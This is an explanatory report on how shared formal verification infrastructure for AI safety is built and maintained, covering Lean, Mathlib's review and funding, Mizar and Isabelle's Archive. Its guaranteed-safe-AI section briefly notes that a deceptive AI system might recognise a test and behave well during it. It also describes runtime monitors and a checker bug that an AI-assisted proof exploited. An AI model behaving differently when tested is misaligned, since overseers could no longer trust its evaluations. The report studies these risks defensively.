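# Organizational models for building shared formal verification infrastructure for AI safety

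## Provable safety for AI and the shared tools it depends on

Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers have long used it on small, expensive pieces of software, such as compilers and the cores of operating systems. Since about 2020, some AI researchers have proposed basing the safety of advanced AI on the same kind of evidence. Their plans, known as provable-safety approaches, vary widely in ambition, but all of them depend on a shared stock of tools, definitions and verified programs. Someone has to build and maintain this stock, which costs more than any single project can pay for.

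### How a machine-checked proof works

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write definitions and proofs that the computer checks. Lean, Isabelle, Rocq and Mizar are four of them. Suppose a programmer wants a function that takes a requested speed and never returns more than 100. In Lean the whole job fits on two lines:

```
def cap (x : Nat) : Nat := min x 100
theorem cap_safe (x : Nat) : cap x ≤ 100 := Nat.min_le_right x 100
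```

The first line is the program, which returns the smaller of x and 100. The second line opens with the specification that, for every natural number x, the output is at most 100. The proof comes after the last `:=` and cites a library theorem that the minimum of two numbers never exceeds the second. The proof checker, the small core of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects proofs, confirms that this theorem establishes the specification and accepts the proof. If the programmer changes the specification to "at most 99", the checker rejects this proof and would reject any other, because the program returns 100 when x is 100. The proof covers every natural number, not only the inputs a programmer might have tested.

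The specification is still incomplete, because a function that always returns 0 also satisfies it, and a car built on that function would never move. No checker can determine whether a specification captures what its author wanted.

Most of the software that produces a proof does not need to be trusted. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a program that searches for a proof can be arbitrarily complicated, because it must output a complete proof in Lean's basic logical language, and the checker examines only that proof. The same applies to proofs written by a language model. Lean's documentation calls the checker the "kernel" (a word with a different meaning in operating systems), and *What is the kernel?* describes it as the minimum machinery needed to build and check statements in Lean's logic.

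The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict ways to check a proof. For honest everyday work, a tick mark in the editor is enough. A more careful reader can have Lean list the axioms behind a theorem, which exposes any step assumed without proof. The strictest check guards against proofs built to deceive, and the manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that class. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment, a tool builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, and one or more checkers confirm that it proves that exact statement. The user must still trust that Lean's logic is sound, that the tool and its sandbox work, that no bug affects every checker at once, and that the statement means what it appears to mean.

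These assumptions can fail. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. An AI system had helped produce the proof, and Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in the checker. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the problem, according to their own account, which skybrian reposted on a discussion forum as *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. An independently written checker called nanoda did not share the bug but had a different one, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that a single crafted proof could have exploited both. The developers promised to invest in more independent checkers.

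Running a verified program requires trusting other software too, including the compiler and the runtime, the code that supports the program while it runs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a programmer's April 2026 test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. Its central theorem is that, for any data smaller than one gigabyte, decompressing the compressed version gives back the original. The programmer had another AI agent attack the code with 16 automated testers for about 19 hours. More than 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find one in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++ and which every Lean program depends on. The tests also crashed the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, for which nobody had written a theorem, using a tiny file whose header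 listed a size of several exabytes.

### The guaranteed safe AI framework

A speed cap is a claim about a program's output. Most of what people want from a safe AI system concerns what happens in the world after the output. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave a common shape to the plans that try to cover this. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that carries a quantitative safety guarantee, and they build the guarantee from three parts:

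- The world model is a mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts, including how the system's outputs change that environment.
- The safety specification states, in the terms of the world model, which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier supplies evidence, open to audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

A safety guarantee can be weaker than an absolute proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and an ordinary proof is the special case in which that bound is zero. They want level 8 or higher for strong guarantees. They object that testing alone assumes the inputs in use will resemble the test inputs, and that a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well during it.

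*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British government research programme, mentions using neural networks to balance power grids. It also describes control systems with three components that engineers certify as a whole: a main controller, a monitor that watches it while it runs, and a backup controller. Suppose the main controller is a neural network that decides every second how much power each station should generate, and the specification allows at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of a blackout per year. (Ammann's own example of a specification limits the probability of harm relative to what would have happened had the system done nothing.) Testing could not show that the chance of a blackout is this low, because it would take hundreds of thousands of years of operation without one.

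A certificate can. A certificate is a piece of evidence that is cheaper to check than to find, and one kind is a function V that gives every state of the grid a danger score. It has to meet four conditions:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at least 1 in every state that counts as a blackout.
3. V is at most 1/100,000 in the starting state.
4. Under the controller, the expected value of V never rises from one second to the next: E[V(next state) | current state] ≤ V(current state).

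Ville's inequality, a standard theorem of probability, then implies that the chance of ever reaching a blackout is at most V(starting state), and so at most 1/100,000. Writing such a function by hand is infeasible for a system this complicated. Ammann's programme aims to find it with AI, by training a second neural network to serve as V, while keeping the checker that confirms the conditions small and trusted.

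The bound holds inside the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The grid controller takes 86,400 steps a day, so an error rate of one in a million per step lowers the guarantee to about 92% after a single day. Keeping model error within the 1 in 100,000 budget for a year would require an ε of around 3 in ten trillion. This is a worst case, and the real system may do much better, but it is why the design includes a monitor and a backup. The monitor checks for signs that the world model no longer fits, and the backup then brings the grid to a safe state. Operators can also keep n small by authorising the system for a limited period and verifying it again before renewal.

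Critics doubt that anyone can model open-ended environments well enough for provable safety to work. Some of the framework's targets need far less modelling, for instance a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

### The layers of shared infrastructure

Even the modest targets presuppose a good deal of work that has nothing to do with any particular AI system. It falls into six layers, some of them far more complete than others:

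- Proof checkers decide whether a proof counts. The July 2026 bug is a reason to have several for each proof assistant, written by different people.
- A formal library is a shared, reusable collection of machine-checked definitions and theorems. Nobody can state the blackout bound, let alone prove it, until somebody has defined probability and expected value in a form the checker accepts.
- Modelling languages let engineers describe a grid, a vehicle or an epidemic so that a verifier can reason about it. Many exist already, including differential equations, Markov processes and Petri nets, and Ammann's programme wants a common foundation in which people can combine them.
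- Specifications for recurring needs, such as "avoids collisions" or "leaks no private keys", are hard to get right and worth reusing. As AI systems take over the proof writing, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them.
- Verified software and hardware carry everything else, since a proof about a controller means little if an attacker can take over the computer underneath it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware.
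- Certificates for neural networks need common formats, methods for finding them and programs that check them. Without these, every team that wants to verify a learned controller has to start afresh.

### Why markets and universities undersupply it

An openly published library of theorems closely fits economists' definition of a public good, because one person's use leaves no less of it for others and its producer cannot easily keep anyone from using it. Much of the economic appeal of provable safety also comes from sharing. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers presumably have to repeat a thorough round of safety tests for every new AI system, whereas good specifications and scalable verification methods, once they exist, make the next system much cheaper to verify. But the first company to pay for these specifications and methods bears nearly the whole cost, while its competitors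 get the same benefit.

Companies pay for some verification. *On Software Infrastructure* (Peisert, 2023) collects statements from Amazon and Microsoft that verifying selected components makes financial sense because it removes bugs that engineers would otherwise keep finding and patching. Peisert attributes these successes largely to that selectiveness and to the enormous scale of the companies' cloud services. Neither company has published its cost figures, so outsiders cannot tell how far the business case extends. In general, Peisert writes, private firms want functional systems quickly and at low cost, and moral arguments will not change that. A cloud provider has an obvious reason to verify the encryption code that protects its customers' data, but much less reason to formalize probability theory for everyone else.

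The Federation of American Scientists observes that academic incentives work against medium and large cross-disciplinary teams, and against projects unlikely to yield publishable results. Infrastructure work tends to need such teams and is often unlikely to yield publishable results. One contributor to a March 2023 discussion on the Lean community's forum had not bothered to write an article about a formalization, preferring to formalize more mathematics. David Loeffler replied that most mathematicians prefer doing new mathematics to writing up the old, but that without journal publications "you won't get an academic job." One exchange proves little about a profession, but it does show the pressure to publish on the people who build the libraries. Independent research organizations avoid this pressure, but according to the Institute for Progress' *Fund Organizations, Not Projects*, even the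 most successful of them struggle to raise money without a clear business case.

Free use can also alienate contributors. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for licences and contributor norms that would protect formal libraries from unrestricted commercial use without attribution. A strict enough licence would make the library less of a public good, so communities that want both openness and recognition have to decide how to balance them.

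AI is making formal verification easier. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), few software engineers could use the tools and verified software took enormous labour, but coding agents are expected to make verification practical for many components that were previously out of reach. The ten agents that built lean-zip are one example. People still have plenty to do when proofs take less work. *Lean Pool* (2026), which describes an AI-maintained archive of formalized mathematics, cites expert assessments of machine-generated mathematics in which the work required appropriate definitions, faithful statements and a library design that others could use, as well as filling the gaps in a proof.

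### Upkeep, and who might do it

A proof that the checker accepts today may fail next year even if no one edits it. Martens, Tosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is truth futureproof?* that machine-checked proofs, like other software, can stop working when the proof assistant's language, libraries or build tools change. If Lean's developers renamed `Nat.min_le_right`, the proof about the speed cap would break, although the fact about minimums would still be true. Martens and colleagues found that several proofs from five to ten years ago no longer run without changes.

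Academic publishing does little to keep proofs working as software changes. At the main programming-languages conferences, reviewers may run a paper's proofs to confirm that they pass, but only once, around the time of publication. Researchers then usually deposit the files in a public archive, which preserves them but does not keep them compatible with newer software. That may be tolerable for a theorem in pure mathematics, since a patient reader can reinstall the old software. But a safety proof has to apply to the program that is running now, and every change to the program, its environment or its specification can require new proof work. Martens and colleagues close by asking who should be responsible for maintaining proof archives, and Ammann lists the upkeep of the programme's open-source tools after its funding ends in 2027 as an open problem.

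Anyone who wants to judge an organization as a home for this work needs answers to four questions.

1. What did the artifact cost, in money or in person-years (the work of one full-time person for one year), and how much of that went on upkeep?
2. Who maintains it, meaning who has the authority to accept changes, and who pays for their time?
3. Why do people contribute, given that the market and the university both reward other things?
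4. How did the handover go, when the people or the funder that built the artifact passed it to those who would keep it working?

Six types of organization have produced large verified artifacts, and some artifacts have moved from one type to another. In a volunteer community, contributors mostly work without pay from the project, and maintainers chosen from among them decide which contributions to accept. A public research body uses government money to employ scientists. A foundation is a permanent nonprofit that holds a project's name and funds, and its members usually provide the money. A government programme pays outside teams to reach a technical goal within a fixed term. A company verifies software for its own products or for paying customers.

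The newest type is the focused research organization (FRO), a time-limited nonprofit team that is run like a startup and builds one public good. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, co-written by the founders of the nonprofit Convergent Research and published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that even well-funded established research centres are poorly placed to assemble such teams quickly. According to Convergent Research's *Lean FRO*, one of its FROs has worked on Lean since July 2023 and has a five-year mission.

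## Mathlib: a volunteer library with compulsory review

Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. Anyone who wants to state a theorem about probability or geometry in Lean normally starts from Mathlib's definitions, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives the library as the main reason for using Lean. A community of users runs it. Every change needs a maintainer's approval, however sound the proof, and for years the community has had too few reviewers for the changes submitted. In 2025 a donor's gift made it possible to hire staff.

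### From 2017 to late 2026

Mathlib began in the summer of 2017. By early 2020 it had 140,000 lines, according to a timeline in *Growing mathlib*, a talk by mathlib maintainer Rothgang. It passed two million lines on October 28, 2025 (van Doorn, *2 million*, 2025). The table combines year-end figures from the Lean Community's *2021* with later ones from Rothgang's talks, the latest of which is *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026).

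| Date | Lines | Theorems | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 455,000 | 44,000 | 132 |
| December 2021 | 745,000 | 73,000 | 209 |
| October 2025 | about 2 million | – | 650 |
| August 2026 | over 2 million | 285,000 | 770 |

The line counts overstate the amount of code because they include comments and blank lines. In van Doorn's thread, another user ran two counting programs over Mathlib's main folders, and both found about 1.25 million lines of definitions, statements and proofs. Lean automatically generates many of the 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions.

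Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) note in *Growing Mathlib* that two older libraries, Mizar's and Isabelle's, have more lines than Mathlib. Mathlib is distinctive as a single integrated library whose parts are all supposed to work together. Rothgang explains that any piece of mathematics might prove useful in combination with any other. For example, somebody proving the blackout bound for a power grid needs a theory of probability that fits the library's real numbers and inequalities. Industry researchers have already used Mathlib to verify SampCert, a framework for differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about people without exposing any individual.

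### How a change gets in

A proposed change to Mathlib takes the form of a pull request, a set of edits that someone submits on the code-hosting site GitHub for others to accept or refuse. The Lean Community's *Maintainers page*, a dashboard of open requests, listed a fairly typical one in May 2026. A new contributor had submitted 151 lines about piecewise linear functions, after refining them with the AI coding agent Claude Code. Such a request goes through five steps:

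1. The contributor opens the pull request and must disclose any use of AI. This one carried the label "LLM-generated".
2. Automatic checks build the library with the change in place and look for added axioms or attempts to tamper with Lean. Scripts label the request by area of mathematics and post a summary of its side effects, such as renamed theorems.
3. Anyone may review it. Reviewers comment on style, documentation, where the code belongs and whether the definitions will suit other users. If they want changes, the label "awaiting-author" takes the request off the review queue until the author has responded.
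4. A member of the appointed reviewer team who thinks the request is ready writes "maintainer merge" in a comment, which notifies the maintainers.
5. A maintainer takes the final decision. A bot then merges the change, provided that the library still passes all its tests.

The request about piecewise linear functions had been in review for 43 days, and about eight people and several bots had taken part. A reviewer had already recommended it, but its author had yet to respond.

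The division between reviewers and maintainers dates from 2022. In July of that year Johan Commelin, writing for the maintainers, announced a "queue crisis" in *PSA* (2022), in which neglected requests were causing stress and blocking other work. At the time 25 maintainers did nearly everything, from moderating the forum to discussing funding. The community had no way to hand over one duty without the rest, which made every appointment weightier than it needed to be. The plan in Commelin's *mathlib organization* (2022) split the duties among several teams and created the role of reviewer. A reviewer's recommendation would be nearly final, and a maintainer, whom Commelin compared to a journal editor, would check only that the change fitted the library as a whole.

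Under the same plan, the members of all the teams elect an administrative team of five to eight people every year to settle procedural questions when the other teams disagree. According to the Lean Community's *Mathlib maintainers*, current maintainers invite new ones to serve two-year terms, which the community expects to renew for anyone still active.

### Why a correct proof still needs a human reader

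Lean checks each proof before a reviewer sees it, so newcomers can propose changes without fear of adding an invalid proof, and reviewers can focus on what Lean cannot check.

Much of the review concerns future upkeep. The Lean Community's *Mathlib's values* says that maintainers who merge code agree to maintain it indefinitely. If a new version of Lean breaks a proof, the maintainers, not the author, have to repair it. They therefore insist on code that is unlikely to break. The community's slogan is that "zero `sorry`s is a starting point, not an end point", where `sorry` is what an author can write in Lean in place of a missing proof.

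Definitions take up much of the rest. Mathlib prefers the most general version of a concept that will work, so that later users need not build their own. Its calculus covers number systems not taught in first-year courses, and it has no separate definition of a vector space because a vector space is a special case of a more general object, the module. A contributor who wrote a new definition of vector spaces could prove correct theorems about them, but none of those theorems would connect directly to the rest of the library.

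Some of Mathlib's conventions would surprise an outsider, and one of them matters for safety proofs. Every function in Lean must return a value, so Mathlib sets the integral of a function that has no proper integral to 0. The same applies to expected values, which are integrals. The certificate for the power grid required that the expected danger score never rise from one second to the next. If the score had no expected value, Mathlib would set it to 0, and the condition would hold however dangerous the grid was. A careful specification therefore has to require separately that the expected value exists. Domain experts and Lean experts both read Mathlib's definitions to catch such problems, and a team writing safety specifications would need readers with both kinds of expertise.

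Newcomers also learn the library's conventions from review comments on their own code, and some later become reviewers. Rothgang adds that review keeps out malicious code and spreads knowledge of each area among several people, so the library does not depend on any one of them.

AI systems have not yet taken over this work. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) used the history of Mathlib's pull requests to test whether language models and AI agents could tell requests that were ready to merge from those that reviewers had sent back or never accepted. All of the requests passed Lean's checks, so the models had to judge the qualities that human reviewers look for, and they struggled to do so.

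### The load on maintainers

Baanen and colleagues counted about 1,500 open pull requests and around 30 maintainers in August 2025, or 50 requests per maintainer. Many open requests are waiting for their authors or for another change to be merged first, so this count overstates the review backlog. The Mathlib Initiative, the staffed organization created with the 2025 gift, put the number waiting for review that autumn at about 300, or ten per maintainer, with a median wait of around two weeks.

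New work arrives quickly, however. GitHub numbers pull requests and issues (bug reports and suggestions) in a single sequence. On November 11, 2025, a contributor to van Doorn's thread pointed out that Mathlib's numbering had reached about 31,400. The request about piecewise linear functions, which was on the dashboard in May 2026, depended on number 38,091. So Mathlib was receiving at least a thousand new items a month, or about 36 for each of the 28 maintainers, though some were issues, which need no decision on merging.

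Reviewers relieve maintainers of some of the work. In a sample of 4,986 merged requests that Rothgang presented in *Scaling mathlib* (2025), reviewers had approved 1,659, or one in three, before maintainers did. Baanen and colleagues reported the same share for the year before their paper, and Rothgang reported it again in August 2026. Maintainers merged the other two thirds without an appointed reviewer's recommendation. Divided evenly among the 28 maintainers at the time, the sample comes to 178 merges each.

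Mathlib had 25 maintainers in September 2022, 28 in January 2025, 26 in October 2025 and 28 in August 2026. These counts hardly support Baanen and colleagues' description of steady growth. The reviewer team has grown more. It began with nine people in September 2022, and by August 2026 there were 32 reviewers in addition to the maintainers. The community has found it easier to recruit reviewers, who make recommendations, than maintainers, who are responsible for the result.

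### The move to Lean 4

Mathlib's largest maintenance job ever came when Lean 4 replaced Lean 3 as its proof assistant. The two are in practice different languages, and Lean 4 could not run any of Mathlib's existing code. The community had to translate the whole library or stay on a version of Lean with no future.

Baanen and colleagues describe how the community ported Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4. Mario Carneiro wrote mathport, a program that produced a best-effort translation of Lean 3 code into Lean 4, while a small group rebuilt the common tactics, the commands that fill in proof steps automatically. In October and November 2022, the community began a coordinated effort to port the mathematical files themselves. Over ten months it ported on the order of a million lines, at about a dozen files a day.

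In many places a faithful translation was impossible. The team chose speed, using workarounds and leaving a "porting note" in the code to describe each problem. When the port ended in summer 2023, the new library contained well over 5,000 of these notes. All the proofs worked, but many were clumsier or slower than they should have been.

The cleanup took much longer than the port. Pietro Monticone sorted and classified the notes in early 2024. In the first quarter of 2025, Anne Baanen, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin dealt with more than two thirds of them, helped by new Lean features that had made many of the workarounds unnecessary. About 1,500 remained in mid-2025, two years after the port. All three had positions at Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, whose goals for its second year had included reducing Mathlib's technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder). Many volunteers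 had worked on the port, which had a clear endpoint, but it took paid staff to get through most of the cleanup.

Since then the community has avoided another jump of that size by updating in small steps. Lean releases a new version every month, and the community keeps a separate copy of Mathlib that follows Lean's nightly builds, so somebody notices a problem within a day or so. If there is no quick fix, they can temporarily switch the old behaviour back on.

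### Software that saves volunteers' time

Most changes that break other people's proofs are trivial, and the most common is renaming. If Lean's developers renamed `Nat.min_le_right`, the theorem behind the speed cap, they could mark the old name as deprecated. The old name would keep working for several months, and anyone who used it would see a warning with the new name. Deprecation works similarly for renamed files. This gives projects that depend on Mathlib time to catch up, though someone still has to make the edits.

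Linters, programs that scan code for known problems, catch much of what reviewers would otherwise have to point out. In August 2025 Mathlib had 26 of its own that check code as people write it, plus others from the software it builds on. Many enforce formatting, while others protect proofs from breaking later. For example, a proof might call `simp`, a tactic that simplifies a statement using a stock of known facts, and then `rw`, which replaces one exact expression with another. If someone later adds a fact to that stock, `simp` may simplify the statement further and remove the expression that `rw` was meant to replace. The proof then fails even though nobody has changed it. A linter warns against this combination before the code enters the library.

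A prototype linter checks for code that Lean accepts but that may not mean what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 evaluates to 0. If a programmer used natural numbers to compute a car's safety margin as the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, a car that could not stop in time would get a margin of 0 instead of a negative one. The linter flags such a subtraction unless the author has shown that the result cannot be negative.

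Mathlib also tracks its technical debt. Every week, a script counts the remaining porting notes and similar markers and posts the change since the previous week to the community's forum. Each pull request also gets its own count. Baanen and colleagues recognise that people may work on the debt the script counts and neglect the rest. The forum therefore has a thread where anyone can list problems that are hard to measure, including unwritten policies that experienced members know.

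Build time needs constant attention too, because every proposed change must wait for the library to compile. A bot reports any change of 5% or more in the benchmarks. One reorganization by Anne Baanen changed how Lean searches for the structure of mathematical objects and cut the computation needed to build the library by 19%. The work added no new mathematics, so a volunteer who had joined to formalize geometry would have had little reason to do it.

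### Why people contribute, and why fewer of them review

Most of the labour in Mathlib has never appeared in a Mathlib budget. Its maintainers are mainly academics who fit the library in around the teaching and research their universities pay them to do. No one has a reliable figure for what the library cost.

One reason to take part is enjoyment, and Rothgang compares formalizing mathematics to playing a video game. Another is wanting to see one's own subject covered. A team of 28 people, many of them undergraduates or from other areas of mathematics, formalized a generalization of Carleson's theorem, a hard result about breaking functions down into waves. Their 35,000 to 40,000 lines of code included many basic facts of harmonic analysis that belong in Mathlib. Such a team has a practical reason to submit these basics, because it has to repair the code in its own repository whenever Mathlib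 changes. Once a maintainer merges the code, the repairs become part of Mathlib's maintenance.

Academic credit is harder to get, since infrastructure seldom leads to journal publications. The main author of the review dashboard, a postdoc in Bonn, describes the work in *mathlib contributions*. It includes about 4,500 lines of Python, about 90% of which the postdoc wrote. The 32 mathematicians at a summit in October 2026 concluded that academic incentives must change and that subject experts should guide the construction and maintenance of formal libraries, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). Few, if any, departments have acted on these recommendations.

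Reviewing suffers most from this arrangement. The author of a merged pull request gets credit for a theorem and has it kept in working order for as long as Mathlib lasts. The reviewer gets neither benefit, and the maintainer who approves the request takes on the repairs. The community tries to compensate with regular group review meetings, held partly so that people can socialize, and with a path from reviewer to maintainer. Expertise in Mathlib now leads to jobs, but some of them are outside the project. Two of the 28 maintainers work at companies that build AI systems for mathematics, one at Google DeepMind and one at Harmonic.

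AI has made the imbalance worse, because a contributor can now produce a plausible request in minutes, while a reviewer needs as long as before to read it. Rothgang worries that well-meant requests from people who do not understand their own AI-written code will burn reviewers out. Mathlib forbids AI-written comments on GitHub and its forum, and was discussing further rules in August 2026. The volunteers behind Godot, a free program for making video games, had the same problem. The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) explains that reviewing is tedious but rewarding when it trains a possible future maintainer, and that this reward is lost when the feedback goes to a machine.

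One response is to put AI-written mathematics in separate libraries. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin proposed one called "merely true", which would include any proof that Lean accepts, without human review. At each new version of Lean, the library would delete whatever no longer compiled and leave AI agents to restore it. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, which reproduces the proposal, favours the absence of human review but raises the concern that large parts of the library would regularly disappear. *Lean Pool* is stricter and uses linters and the judgement of language models. Tau Ceti, which Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating, comes closer to Mathlib's standards. According to Lean FRO's plan for late 2026, people choose the mathematical targets, AI systems write and maintain the proofs, and AI reviewers judge each request against published criteria.

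These libraries keep some of the many submissions out of Mathlib's queue, but they cannot replace the work of its reviewers. Several Mathlib maintainers and colleagues argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it, and recall a project whose members found it easier to redo AI-written code than to clean it up.

### The Gerko gift and the Mathlib Initiative

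In July 2025 Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million to Lean FRO and Mathlib. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, half went to Lean FRO, mainly for a friendlier interface, and half to Mathlib. If a full-time employee costs $200,000 a year with overheads, which is only a guess, Mathlib's half would pay for five people for five years.

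The Mathlib community has no legal existence and cannot easily employ anyone, so the money went to a new body, the Mathlib Initiative, which launched in September 2025. It is legally a programme of Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that sets up and runs projects for donors. Oliver Nash, now one of the Initiative's managers, explained in Massot's *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion* (2025) that such a programme can stay there indefinitely or become an independent nonprofit. Patrick Massot, a maintainer and professor in Paris, thought Renaissance Philanthropy was essential for payroll, hiring and legal work because "nobody here is competent to do that or even willing to learn."

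In the plan for its first year, October 2025 to September 2026, the Mathlib Initiative calls the review queue the main constraint on Mathlib's growth. It promised an editorial team of research mathematicians to sort the queue, give first reviews and pass requests to the right experts. Its target was for 90% of review rounds to get a response in under a week by September 2026. Each round is measured from when a contributor submits a request, or sends it back after making changes, until the next response. A request that needs five rounds could therefore spend a month in review even if every response met the target, so the 43 days taken by the request about piecewise linear functions don't show whether its reviews were that fast.

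It is unclear whether the Initiative met the target. The quarterly reports it promised would settle the question, since they were to give the median response time and the share of rounds completed within one, two and four weeks. Rothgang, who lists the Initiative as an affiliation, gave the number of reviewers but no response times in a talk a few weeks before the deadline. He also said that Mathlib can grow only if its reviewer base grows, and announced a training camp for reviewers in January 2027, so review was evidently still in short supply.

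Bryan Gin-ge Chen, one of the Initiative's engineers, now maintains the review dashboard as part of a paid job, taking over from a postdoc who did it in their spare time. In its plan, the Initiative also undertook to design a common timetable and tools for updating libraries built on Mathlib, any of which can run into version conflicts. For example, if one team has built a model of a power grid on the March version of Mathlib and another has built a theory of controllers on the June version, nobody can combine the two until somebody updates one of them.

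Funding is the arrangement's obvious weak point. The maintainers promise to look after merged code indefinitely, but the Initiative started with one man's gift. The same donor's money started Lean FRO's new interface work, and XTX Markets is also the founding donor of the AI for Math Fund, which Renaissance Philanthropy runs. If the Initiative closed, Mathlib would still have its maintainers and their right to merge changes, but it would lose the people whose job is to work on the review queue. The community would again have to do that work on evenings and weekends, with a larger library than before.

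### Who speaks for Mathlib

When Commelin announced the Initiative, he stated that the maintainer team would keep control of decisions about the library, however much reviewing the Initiative's staff did. Chris Hughes, another member of the community, doubted that outsiders would grasp the distinction. He pointed out in Massot's thread in September 2025 that the Initiative would be the only legal entity with "Mathlib" in its name, and that most people would assume it ran the library. A company or government office that wanted an agreement with Mathlib would naturally write to the Initiative, because it could sign one.

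In November 2025 the Initiative opened a public list where anyone can request work from it, and Nash promised that the staff would consider every entry. The list lets the community direct the Initiative's attention but not control its budget.

In practice the two groups overlap. The official list of 28 maintainers includes five who work for the Initiative, including its director, Commelin, and two senior managers. Three more work for Lean FRO. Neither organization's staff could outvote the remaining maintainers, and according to Rothgang the team avoids majority votes, looks for consensus and holds nearly all its technical discussions in public. Even so, the Initiative's staff can spend more time on a long discussion than a professor who also has to teach.

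## The Mizar library and the Archive of Formal Proofs: libraries run like journals

Contributors to Mathlib all edit one codebase. Two older libraries, the Mizar Mathematical Library and Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, instead accept self-contained articles, each with a title and named authors. The author gets a publication, and others do most of the work of keeping it valid. A small committee also rewrites accepted Mizar articles so that they fit together, while the Archive's editors mostly leave the mathematics as the author wrote it.

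### Mizar: articles that a committee may rewrite

Andrzej Trybulec designed the Mizar language in 1973, according to *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* (2023). The library began on January 1, 1989, with three articles. The Association of Mizar Users, based in Białystok, Poland, maintains the software and has owned the library's copyright. *Licensing the Mizar Mathematical Library* (2011) explains that authors, typically members of the association, had to sign over their copyright when they submitted an article, probably because the core developers expected to reorganize the library many times.

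The association appoints a Library Committee, which accepts articles, arranges reviews and publishes official releases. The committee also revises articles after accepting them (*A Wiki for Mizar*, 2010). It updates them when the language gains new features, moves theorems to more suitable places, and gathers scattered material on one topic into new encyclopedia articles. After a reorganization, the whole library has to pass the checker again, sometimes many times before a release (*Parallelizing Mizar*, 2012). In 2010, about three people did most of this work.

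In return for giving up control, authors get a publication. Software turns each formalization into a readable paper, which a special journal publishes, according to *Experiences from Exporting Major Proof Assistant Libraries* (2020). Review became compulsory in 2006, when the Mizar library also gained tools to detect duplicate lemmas. Baanen and colleagues report that the library has 3.7 million lines. They suggest that it may be the largest library of formalized mathematics, since about half of the Archive's articles concern particular algorithms.

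Its growth has slowed, however. *Theorem Proving in Large Formal Mathematics as an Emerging AI Field* (2012) gives just over 1,100 articles, or about 46 a year since 1989. By April 2023 there were 1,434, or about 30 a year since 2012. Mizar's small community had little contact with users of other proof assistants, and its syntax is unlike theirs, which made it hard to recruit people from outside the Białystok circle. A committee of a few people can also do only a limited amount of reorganizing. The article counts don't distinguish these causes from competition by Lean and Isabelle, which were attracting newcomers over the same years.

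Isolation affected checking too. *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* began as an attempt to extract proofs that a tool unconnected with Mizar could check. This was harder than expected, and the project instead produced a second checker that works the same way as the original. The second checker can expose programming errors in the first, but probably not a flaw in the method they share.

### How an entry gets into the Archive

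Tobias Nipkow and Gerwin Klein founded the Archive of Formal Proofs in 2004 for users of Isabelle, a proof assistant that dates from 1986. Eberl's *The Archive of Formal Proofs* reports 929 articles by 566 authors and 5.3 million lines in 2025, while Baanen and colleagues give 4.8 million lines for the same year. The Archive relies on its editors' time and on servers belonging to Nipkow's research group in Munich. Nine of the ten editors named on the Archive's *About* page list a university as an employer, so universities have in effect paid for much of the work.

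A submission goes through four steps:

1. The author uploads the proofs with an abstract and references to the sources behind them. The proofs may not contain `sorry`.
2. A server builds the entry in a sandbox, and a linter checks its style.
3. An editor claims the submission and almost always reviews it without outside help. This takes between a few days and several weeks.
4. If the editor accepts the entry, it appears on the website immediately. An editor later adds it to the development version, where it often breaks something minor.

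The Archive's standard for accepting entries is fairly low. An entry should formalize what it claims to, contain more than trivialities and avoid brittle proof steps. Eberl, one of the editors, concedes that the editors lack the time and expertise to guarantee even the first of these. Diekmann's thesis *Provably Secure Networks* (2017), which produced several entries, warns that acceptance guarantees sound proofs but not useful results. The Archive could therefore accept a flawed safety specification.

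The Archive has a serial number like a journal's, and dblp, a widely used index of computer science publications, has covered it since 2012. Authors can therefore list an entry on a CV. Eberl nevertheless compares the Archive to a data repository such as Zenodo, except that the Archive's editors guarantee that every entry will continue to work.

### What happens when Isabelle changes

Officially, authors are responsible for much of that guarantee. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Entry Submission* page requires them to maintain their entries or nominate someone else to, and warns that Isabelle's developers cannot fully maintain the whole collection. In practice the developers do most of the repairs, as *Reliably Reproducing Machine-Checked Proofs with the Coq Platform* (2022) observes. Eberl thinks it is unrealistic to expect authors to keep up with changes to Isabelle indefinitely.

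The work leading up to a new release runs as follows:

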